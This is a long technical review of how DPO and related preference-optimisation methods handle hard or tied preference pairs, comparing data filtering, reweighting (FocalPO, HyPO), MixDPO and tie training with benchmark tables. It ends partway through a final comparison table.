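The argument usually starts from a finding by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They used DPO to train three language models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. During training, they checked 1,000 of the training pairs and counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In the run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the model began to overfit. It had mostly widened the margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

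They attribute this to the reference model, which determines how far training must go. Let c be the log probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, both under the reference model. In the egg example, the reference model gave the ten-minute answer a log probability of −12 and the four-minute answer −9, so c is 3. The trained model prefers the chosen response only once the reward margin Δ reaches βc, so the loss on the pair must fall to −log σ(βc).

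With β at 0.1, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, and the egg pair changes order when its loss falls to 0.55. For a pair of long responses, c could easily be 30. That pair would change order only when its loss fell to 0.05, and by then its weight in the gradient would also have shrunk to 0.05.

As Chen and colleagues note, these misranked pairs aren't necessarily misclassified, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model. They also found that margins kept growing on the pairs whose ranking stayed wrong, so DPO was learning from those pairs, but not enough to overcome the reference model's preference. The result is good evidence that DPO seldom reverses a ranking, at least on the one dataset tested, but weak evidence that the pairs can't be learned. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and fresh responses from the model being trained.

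Reversing every ranking isn't always the right goal either. If a share *a* of annotators prefers the chosen response, perfect optimisation multiplies the reference model's odds for that response by [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β). Suppose 70% prefer the ten-minute answer, but the four-minute answer is 20 times as likely under the reference model. With β at 0.1, the odds for the ten-minute answer grow about 4,800-fold, which reverses the ranking. With β at 1, they grow only 2.3-fold, and the four-minute answer is still about 9 times as likely under the optimal model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) analyses this case and shows that the DPO loss keeps pushing the model towards the chosen response, so DPO and RLHF no longer have the same solution.

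Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the idea that persisting with hard pairs has a downside. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers. Once the model had moved far from its reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the judge preferred its answers less often.

#### Two later explanations

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, blame the reference term and reach the opposite practical conclusion. In the egg example, training moved the two log probabilities to −11 and −10. With β at 1, the reward margin is 2 and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12, although the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The paper calls this premature satisfaction. Its method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever that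 model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, which raises the weight here to 0.73.

HyPO's change to DPO improved results, which is evidence against the view that misranked pairs mostly do more harm than good. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with HyPO. An ablation on two versions of the model suggests that the change alone adds nearly 5 points to the average win rate. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify errors where the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

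Another possible cause is that the model can't represent the correct ranking of all the responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Of 60 comparisons, 50 are between the first response and the third. To fit them, DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one, to 0.21, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each pair, its probability is 0.48.

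This example is a problem for the strategy of dropping pairs the model gets wrong. In the unbalanced case, the misclassified pairs are the ten that contain the best response. Dropping them would remove all the evidence for that response and make the error permanent.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues make the fullest case for dropping hard pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). They argue that some pairs, even correctly labeled ones, exceed a model's capacity, and that training on them makes the model worse.

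They first measured difficulty by a pair's learned step, the training step after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4. Their experiments set β to 0.01, so the log odds must move by 40 to reach that margin. They measured learned steps only on pairs outside the training set, so that the steps wouldn't depend on when the model saw a pair. Across 40 runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 300 test pairs crossed the threshold in much the same order. Difficulty in this sense therefore seems to be mostly a property of the pair, at least for models of similar size.

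Computing learned steps for a whole dataset would be expensive, because it means evaluating every pair after every update. Selective DPO uses validation loss instead:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model with DPO on each.
2. Compute each model's loss on the pairs in the half it didn't see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, for a total of six models and three losses per pair.
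4. Average the three losses and keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average.
5. Train the final model with DPO on those pairs, from the easiest to the hardest.

For each of the four models, average validation loss had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with average learned step. Training the six extra models took about as much compute as three ordinary training runs.

Because the loss is −log σ(Δ), the pairs with the lowest loss are those with the largest positive margins. Selective DPO is therefore almost the reverse of Qi and colleagues' rule, which keeps the pairs with the smallest or most negative margins. Both groups report that their rule beats training on all the data in at least some settings.

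#### Results against ordinary DPO

Gao and colleagues compared the method with DPO on UltraFeedback, using two automated tests of chat ability, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2 and an older version of GPT-4 in Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
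|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The DPO baseline used to measure these large gains is probably too weak. Gao and colleagues took its scores from an earlier paper. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO for their work on FocalPO, it scored 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction and 16.4% on Arena-Hard. Yuan and colleagues got 24.3% and 23.0% with DPO on a comparable Llama 3 model. Compared with these scores, Selective DPO is ahead by about 6 points on one measure and by about 1 point or less on the other three. These comparisons are rough because training and generation details differ between papers, but they suggest that much of the reported gain comes from the choice of baseline.

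A second experiment is better controlled: Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and then reused it for the other versions. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. The judge was a reward model, which may have its own biases, but the pattern also held on a second, smaller dataset.

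### Tests of rival explanations

Hard pairs might do harm for reasons unrelated to the model's capacity. Gao and colleagues tested three, all with the Mistral model and the smaller dataset, which has about 7,000 pairs:

- **Wrong labels.** They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.
- **A sudden change of data.** A model that moves from easy to hard pairs might forget what it has learned. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, but this brought no improvement.
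- **A poor learning rate.** Neither a higher nor a lower rate removed the decline or delayed it.

The first test rules out only the possibility that most of the hardest pairs are mislabelled. If a third of them have wrong labels, reversing every label corrects that third and corrupts the other two thirds, so performance should drop even though many of the original labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues also ran the test on the cleaner of their two datasets. Hard pairs did more damage on the other, UltraFeedback, which they acknowledge contains labelling errors.

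A more selective correction on UltraFeedback reversed a label only when a separate reward model flagged it as wrong. This raised the length-corrected win rate by less than 1 point on both models. The result is better evidence than the mass reversal against the idea that wrong labels explain the harm from hard pairs, though it depends on how well the reward model finds the errors.

To test the capacity explanation, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the smaller dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. They fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs per size and took its peak as the best share of the data. This share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

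This is the paper's best evidence that difficulty depends on the model. If the pairs beyond the 64% mark were just bad data, a larger model shouldn't benefit from them. If it only tolerated bad data better, its performance would level off past that mark rather than keep improving. Three model sizes from one family, tested on one small dataset, are too few to extrapolate from confidently. But if the trend continues, much larger models would need to drop few pairs or none, and the case for filtering would apply mainly to small models.

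The examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that pairs are hard for several reasons. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of giggling and exclamation marks. Near the 60% mark, the labels are right but the tasks are hard, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response is an effusive message about the World Cup, while the rejected one answers a multiple-choice question in a single word. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled", shifted in style or conceptually complex. A cutoff at 50% would discard both the useful addition pair and the dubious World Cup pair.

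### What filtering by difficulty costs

Mathematics suffers most. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Selective DPO scored lower than DPO on all four models.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO, easiest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse on Mistral partly to missing mathematical pairs and partly to format, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping the easiest 60% instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The added tenth evidently contained something the model needed, whether arithmetic or the habit of giving a bare answer. Keeping only the hardest tenth also lowered reasoning scores in most of the experiments by Qi and colleagues, so neither extreme seems safe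 for mathematics.

Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers. On Mistral, its raw win rate is higher than its length-corrected one, while for DPO the reverse is true. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bias in the data causes this, and they leave the problem unsolved. They also state that they designed and tested the principle only for DPO, which limits its direct use in RLHF with a separate reward model.

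Which pairs to drop should also depend on the model being trained. A 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat from a difficulty ranking made by 3-billion-parameter models, but less than from its own ranking. A developer therefore can't expect one filtered dataset to suit every model.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) offers some independent support for the basic observation. Ordinary DPO training on 5,000 difficult pairs progressed more slowly and gave worse results than training on easier ones. But the paper therefore proposes changing the training target for difficult pairs, and objects to the common practice of discarding them.

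### FocalPO

A developer can also keep every pair and reduce the weight of those the model gets badly wrong. FocalPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, does this by multiplying the DPO loss by a power of p, the probability σ(Δ) that the model gives to the label:

L = −p^γ log p.

Unlike the original focal factor, (1 − p)^γ, this one shrinks the loss on examples the model gets wrong. By the chain rule, a pair's weight in the gradient is

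p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

For γ = 0, this is the ordinary weight 1 − p. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 throughout. They also tested the original focal factor with γ = 1, which has the opposite emphasis. The table compares the weights.

| Reward margin Δ | DPO | FocalPO, p^0.05 | Emphasis on errors, (1 − p)^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
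| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Under the FocalPO formula, the weights peak at a margin near −2.2 when γ = 0.05, the setting Liu and colleagues tested, although they describe a bell-shaped curve with its peak close to zero. The peak would reach zero only at a γ of about 0.4. At γ = 0.05, a pair misclassified with a margin of −3 still gets about 15 times the weight of a pair correctly ranked with a margin of 3, compared with 20 times in DPO.

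FocalPO therefore conflicts with only part of hard-example mining. It reduces the weight of badly misclassified pairs, but near-ties keep about 93% of their ordinary weight, and mildly misclassified pairs still get more weight than near-ties. A developer could combine FocalPO with a method that samples near-ties more often, because the two would not conflict much.

#### Results of FocalPO

On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, FocalPO scored 54.7% with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, compared with 48.2% for DPO, and 22.5% with Mistral, compared with 20.6%. The gains on Arena-Hard were smaller, at 1.5 and 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues later reran both methods on four models. FocalPO beat DPO on the length-corrected measure for all four, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and on Arena-Hard for three.

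This replication makes it fairly likely that FocalPO helps, but it is less clear why. For margins between −1 and 1, its weights are only about 3% to 12% below DPO's, and with β at 0.01, the log odds must move by more than 100 to push a margin outside that range. A 6-point gain from such a small change is surprising, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it.

Chen and colleagues' results, which Liu and colleagues give as their motivation for FocalPO, don't fully support its design either. Chen and colleagues studied pairs whose chosen response had a lower probability than the rejected one, and FocalPO doesn't select pairs on that basis. Liu and colleagues write that DPO fails to fix pairs the implicit reward model got wrong before training, but the implicit reward is zero for every response at that point, so it gets no pair wrong.

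The same distinction explains how FocalPO and HyPO can both improve on DPO even though they seem to do opposite things. FocalPO weakens updates on pairs with a negative reward margin, while HyPO strengthens updates on pairs the reference model ranked wrongly, many of which have a positive margin. On the two Llama 3 models Yuan and colleagues tested, raw and length-corrected win rates averaged about 32% for DPO, 35% for FocalPO and 37% for HyPO without its two added refinements.

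#### Emphasis on correct or incorrect pairs

Liu and colleagues also compared a version that favoured pairs the model ranks incorrectly with one that favoured pairs it already ranks correctly. The first did worse than DPO and the second did better, which they take as support for concentrating on the correctly ranked pairs.

The comparison is uneven because the two exponents differ by a factor of 20. Emphasizing errors with γ = 1 removes more than 90% of the weight of a pair correctly ranked with a margin of 3, while FocalPO with γ = 0.05 removes only 27% of the weight of a pair misclassified with a margin of −3. The version that emphasized errors may have failed because it almost stopped training on pairs the model had already learned, not because it emphasized errors. Both versions also used the same learning rate, although their updates differ in size.

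Setting both exponents to 1 wouldn't fix the problem, because with γ = 1 the FocalPO weight becomes negative once the margin falls below about −0.5, and training would push those pairs further in the wrong direction. A fair test would use small exponents on both sides and tune the learning rate for each. The current result shows that a strong emphasis on errors can hurt DPO, but we won't know whether a mild emphasis would too until someone runs that test.

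*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discounts only comparisons that disagree with the model. In simulations with randomly reversed labels, its relative error in estimating the true preferences was 0.38, compared with 0.63 for DPO. With clean labels, its error was slightly higher than DPO's, at 0.18 compared with 0.16. In these simulations, the discount seems to help with noisy labels much more than it hurts with clean ones, but its value in practice depends on how many labels on hard pairs are wrong.

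### What laboratories discard

Developers of large models have discarded close comparisons for years, usually without calling them hard. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its training data. Anthropic left out ties and every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

Meta followed a similar rule for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta used only pairs with the first two ratings to train the reward model and run DPO, and discarded the rest because their responses were similar. It also removed the margin term from the Llama 2 loss, because the term helped less as the data grew.

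Both rules use the annotator's rating gap, not the reward model's margin. Meta's filter would therefore keep a misclassified pair if the annotator had marked the chosen response "significantly better". Some of Meta's data also included a third response, an edited and improved version of the chosen one. So Meta was removing pairs with a small rating gap while adding pairs that probably had similar wording but a known difference in quality.

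Such rules can discard a lot of data. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in both training and evaluation, and ties make up 26% of the annotations in the public dataset it uses.

Another option is to build pairs with a wide gap from the start. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of fully open models, the developers took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone made the starting model worse, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code. The gains therefore came from the contrast between the responses. But *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) points out that pairs from the same two models can differ enormously, so a wide gap between the models doesn't guarantee a wide gap in every pair.

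It's also uncertain how much the gap itself matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters more, and that making the rejected one worse adds little once the two are different enough. If so, filters that require a wide gap may work partly because the pairs they keep have better chosen responses. None of the laboratory rules described here comes with a test that separates the two effects.

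The clearest evidence on filtering data for separate reward models comes from *WorldPM* (2025), which used existing reward models to filter preference pairs from public forums. Filtering raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% on pairs from Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% on pairs from StackExchange. The benefit depends heavily on the source. The unfiltered StackExchange data were already nearly as good as the filtered Quora data and had little left to remove.

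*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the pairs on which its reward models agree with the label and reverses the label on the others instead of deleting them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) drops easy pairs. It generates synthetic pairs with a known target label and, when that label is a preference, keeps only the pairs for which a baseline reward model gives the label a probability below 0.8. Dropping pairs that a model already gets right is reasonable when the developer has good reason to trust the labels on the rest.

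In a different part of its training data, the supervised examples for code, Meta initially kept only responses that a judge model scored as perfect. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. The team then revised some of the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

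## The case for keeping hard pairs under a different training target

Suppose two answers to a question about how long to boil an egg both say ten minutes, but one takes a single sentence and the other three. An annotator forced to choose picks the longer one. The pair shows that two extra sentences shouldn't change the reward, but the ordinary loss keeps widening the margin in favour of the longer answer, so the model learns to reward length. Giving the pair extra weight makes the model learn that mistake faster, and dropping it loses the information.

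Some researchers keep hard pairs but change what the model should learn from them. One method trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Another trains the model to give both responses the same reward.

### MixDPO

Jinlong Pang and colleagues propose the first method, MixDPO, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between the scores a language model judge gives its two responses. In UltraFeedback, about half of the 61,000 pairs have a gap below 1 point.

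Their finding that DPO works worse on difficult pairs comes from splitting UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 pairs from each. As the gap narrowed, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell and the model learned smaller reward margins. Pang and colleagues blame likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability even though the preference loss improves. Their method avoids this by switching the loss:

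1. Sort the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest.
2. Train with DPO, in that order, on every pair with a gap of at least 0.5.
3. Train on the remaining 7,387 pairs with the ordinary supervised loss, L = −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_t is the t-th token of the chosen response and T is its length.

The third step discards the comparison. The rejected response doesn't appear in the loss, so the update would be the same whatever that response said. In the original egg pair, making "Ten" more likely as the first word does take some probability from "Four", but this would happen even if the rejected response began with a different word.

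Pang and colleagues compared the method with DPO and Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first three score columns show win rates in percent. MT-Bench, another chat test, is scored out of 10.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
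| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard it scored almost 4 points below DPO with Llama and gained almost nothing with Mistral. It avoided the drop in math performance that filtering can cause. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 38.5% both before preference training and after MixDPO, compared with 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO.

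#### What the hard pairs contribute

The most direct evidence that the hard pairs help comes from an ablation in which every run had the same DPO stage. Adding supervised training on the hard pairs after DPO gave a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO alone. But the paper has no run that ends with supervised training on 7,387 chosen responses from easy pairs. Pang and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage works partly by restraining long answers, and easy pairs might do that equally well.

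The closest thing to this control is a test of robustness to noisy ratings that swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest. The length-corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's, so it evidently matters which pairs get which loss. However, the swap also moved the hardest pairs into the DPO stage, and the win rate may have fallen because they did harm there.

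Raising the threshold sends more pairs to the supervised stage and sharply lowers the win rate. A threshold of 1 marked 18,653 pairs as hard and gave a length-corrected win rate of 6.5%. A threshold of 1.5 marked 30,653 pairs as hard and gave 3.8%, and the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, well below the 10.2% the model scored before any preference training. Supervised training on every chosen response, without DPO, gave a length-corrected rate of 0.3%. The size of these drops suggests that the comparisons discarded from pairs with modest rating gaps were useful for training.

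The threshold of 0.5 probably works because many of the pairs below it are ties in the judge's ratings. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues used 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical scores. These pairs have a gap of zero, so they presumably make up more than half of the 7,387 pairs below the threshold. Their labels don't reflect a judgement that one response is better, so discarding the comparison loses nothing. Two DPO runs, each on 2,000 of these pairs, left the Llama model slightly worse, at 2.7% and 2.9% compared with 3.7% before training.

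MixDPO's results also seem to depend on how one measures difficulty. When Pang and colleagues replaced the rating gap with the margin of a separate reward model, the length-corrected win rate on Llama was 7.1%, below DPO's, though they used a lower learning rate for that run. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama, the two measures gave similar win rates of 29.0% and 29.5%, both above DPO's 19.5%.

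### Loss functions that model ties

A dataset that records ties allows a more direct solution, which is to give the preference model a third outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built two such models into DPO. One of them, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive differences smaller than a threshold α. It sets

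P(chosen wins) = σ(Δ − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(Δ − α) · σ(−Δ − α).

With α = log 3, or about 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. For a pair labeled as a tie, the slope of the loss at a reward margin of Δ is σ(α + Δ) − σ(α − Δ). The slope is zero at a margin of zero and about 0.37 at a margin of 1, so training pulls the two rewards together. For a clear win, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra required margin of 1.1. The tie model's loss therefore requires more separation on clear pairs and none on ties, whereas failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning requires more on the pairs with the smallest margins.

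Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The two with the most different scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a tied pair. When they gave plain DPO the tied pairs as if one translation had won, translations got worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The versions of DPO that model ties could use the same pairs without this loss. Ties are therefore safe to include with those versions, but the experiment doesn't show that they improve the result.

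Later evidence is mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on fast video generation, uses a tie-aware loss for its reward model because plain Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable margins. *RENEW* (2026) compares dropping ties with labeling them 0.5, for models that learn to predict how simple puzzle environments behave. The difference was small, and the better option varied by environment. In *RENEW*, a tie means two predictions have equal error, and such pairs may not differ in any misleading feature that the model could learn to ignore.

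### Tie training

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal features, which determine how good a response is, from spurious features, which only accompany quality in the training data. Length is a typical example of the latter. The paper's method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and leaves the loss function unchanged.

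#### Why ordinary preferences leave weight on length

Take a reward with two features, w_q × quality + w_l × length. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. When margins are small, a pair's gradient weight σ(−Δ) is close to ½ − Δ/4. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives

S_qq w_q + S_ql w_l = 2m_q,

S_ql w_q + S_ll w_l = 2m_l.

Here m_q and m_l are the average differences in quality and length, and each S is the average product of two differences. Suppose S_qq and S_ll are 1, S_ql is 0.5, and chosen responses are on average 0.4 better and 0.3 longer. The solution is w_q = 0.67 and w_l = 0.27, so the model rewards length. More data of the same kind makes the estimates of these averages more precise but does not change the weight on length.

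Making chosen and rejected responses equally long on average (m_l = 0) doesn't solve the problem, because the weight on length becomes −0.53 and the model penalises long answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels average differences in style but acknowledges that this leaves style correlated with content.

The weight on length is zero only if m_l is exactly 0.2. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning that they vanish only when terms cancel exactly, as here. This cancellation occurs when annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality, and the reward model can measure quality exactly. The reward that best fits unlimited data is then the true one, with no weight on length. Lasting reliance on length therefore needs a further cause. Annotators may like long answers for their own sake, or length may be easier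 for the model to measure than quality. Both seem likely in practice, the second because counting words is much easier than checking a proof.

#### The two-way loss

Tie training labels each tie at random, or includes it twice with opposite labels. In the second case, the average loss on the pair is

L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

Its derivative is

dL_tie/dΔ = ½ [σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ)] = ½ tanh(Δ/2),

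which is zero only at Δ = 0. The second derivative, σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), is always positive, so this point is the minimum. The loss there is 0.69, and it rises to 0.81 at a margin of 1 in either direction.

Together, the two labels push the rewards towards equality. If the model scores the longer answer higher by 1, the label favouring that answer pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.27, while the opposite label pushes it down with a weight of 0.73. The net push is downward until the rewards are equal. Random labels have the same effect on average, although each one pushes the margin in an arbitrary direction.

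In the example above, let ties make up 30% of the training pairs, and let their length differences have a mean square of 5. The weight on length drops from 0.27 to 0.07. The weight on quality rises from 0.67 to 0.77, because length no longer takes credit for differences that quality explains. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues show that, when ties vary equally in all spurious directions and ordinary pairs do too, the spurious weights shrink at least to a fraction

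a / (a + (1 − a)s)

of their former size, where a is the share of ordinary pairs and s is the mean-square spurious difference in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. With a = 0.7 and s = 5, this is 0.32.

The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. In simulations, approximate ties still worked when the mean squared difference between responses was 0.1 in quality and 5 in spurious features. As the quality differences grow, the method also starts to shrink the weight on quality.

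#### Results of tie training

The first nonlinear test used a small neural network and artificial data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues mixed the causal and spurious features so that the network didn't receive them as separate inputs, then measured accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% without ties, whether the network trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

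This experiment is good evidence that more data can fail to fix the problem, but its setup makes that outcome more likely. The causal features are noisy measurements of quality, while one spurious feature tracks quality almost perfectly, so relying on the spurious feature is the best strategy on the training data. The experiment therefore resembles cases where a superficial feature is easier to measure than quality.

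A language model test used generated pairs of hotel descriptions to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend the better hotel. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details were irrelevant, but they correlated almost perfectly with the right answer in training. Informative ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value but the largest possible difference in the irrelevant details. In uninformative ties, those details varied with the hotels' small differences in value. Ties made up 30% of the data in each run that used them.

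| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, so the models that used them also had more training. The uninformative ties control for this. They account for 13 of the 23 points gained on the reversed test, which may come partly from the additional training, and the stronger contrast in informative ties accounts for the other 10. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) reply in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that extra ordinary pairs didn't help the neural network, but they didn't run that control on the language model.

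Another result in the table remains unexplained. With informative ties, the model did best when the correlation held, but it did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If the model still gave the irrelevant details some weight, positive or negative, the result with no correlation would fall between the other two.

A small number of ties may be enough to improve accuracy on the reversed test. In a separate set of runs, accuracy rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, or about 560 pairs, and by 22 points when they made up half.

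#### Where ties come from

The hotel experiment has a formula for true value, which real preference data lack. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues suggest creating ties by changing a known spurious feature, such as length, while preserving the content. If developers don't know which feature to target, they can vary several plausible ones. They might also combine responses from different prompts to form ties that vary in many directions at once. How to construct ties reliably at scale remains an open problem.

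A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post notes that developers can't observe quality directly, so they will pick responses that look equally good after careful inspection. Tie training can then reduce the weight on whatever looks good at first glance, but it can't correct mistakes that survive that inspection. Someone replying in the thread concedes this. Any method that relies on human judgement has this limit, but it matters here because a mistaken tie teaches the model to ignore something that affects quality.

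### Selective Tie Learning

The slope ½ tanh(Δ/2) also shows that some ties teach nothing. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, the two-way loss is at its minimum and the pair causes no update. The useful ties are those that the model wrongly separates. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, turn this into a selection rule:

1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs.
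2. Build a pool of ties by editing the spurious features of chosen responses.
3. Compute the margin of each tie under that model.
4. Keep the ties with the largest absolute margins.
5. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues also derived a more exact rule, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. In a linear simulation, the estimates had an error of about 4% and correctly predicted whether a tie would help or hurt in 99.8% of cases. The exact rule needs gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, while the margin rule needs only the models' ordinary outputs. The researchers prove that, to a first approximation, the margin rule is the best available without that extra information if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution.

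They tested the rules on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the safe response was always the right choice, but it usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Removing the emojis from a safe response produced a tie. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed tests was:

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
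| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. These are large gains for a rule that is easy to apply, though both tasks used a 1-billion-parameter model and spurious features that the experimenters controlled.

The rule amounts to hard-example mining with a different label. It concentrates on the pairs with the highest two-way loss, which are the opposite of near-ties. Searching for pairs with small margins would mainly find the true ties that the model already handles correctly.

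The rule could also be risky on natural data. Among pairs believed to be ties, those with the largest margins may include some where the margin reflects a real difference. Selecting them would then concentrate training on mistaken ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues mostly avoid this by creating each tie with a controlled edit, and they leave constructing reliable ties from natural data to future work.

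### A larger margin or equal rewards

The failure-aware method and tie training can impose incompatible constraints on the same pair. Patel and colleagues impose a constraint of the form Δ ≥ M on a failure, with M above zero, while a tie imposes Δ = 0. Thornley and colleagues point out that an equality is a stronger constraint than an inequality. In a linear model, Δ > 0 leaves half of all possible weight vectors, while Δ = 0 leaves only the flat boundary between the two halves. Both methods shrink the feasible reward set, but no reward can satisfy both constraints, so at least one of them must exclude the true reward.

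The table applies the two methods to three pairs. Each number is the push on the margin, and a negative number means training reduces the margin. The failure-aware method flags pairs with a margin of 0.5 or less and adds a term with a temperature of 0.5. The table shows this term before any further multiplication.

| Pair | Reward margin | Ordinary loss | Added failure term | Two-way loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
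| Two correct answers, the longer one chosen | 0.3 | +0.43 | +0.71 | −0.07 |
| "Ten minutes" chosen over "four minutes" | 0.3 | +0.43 | +0.71 | −0.07 |
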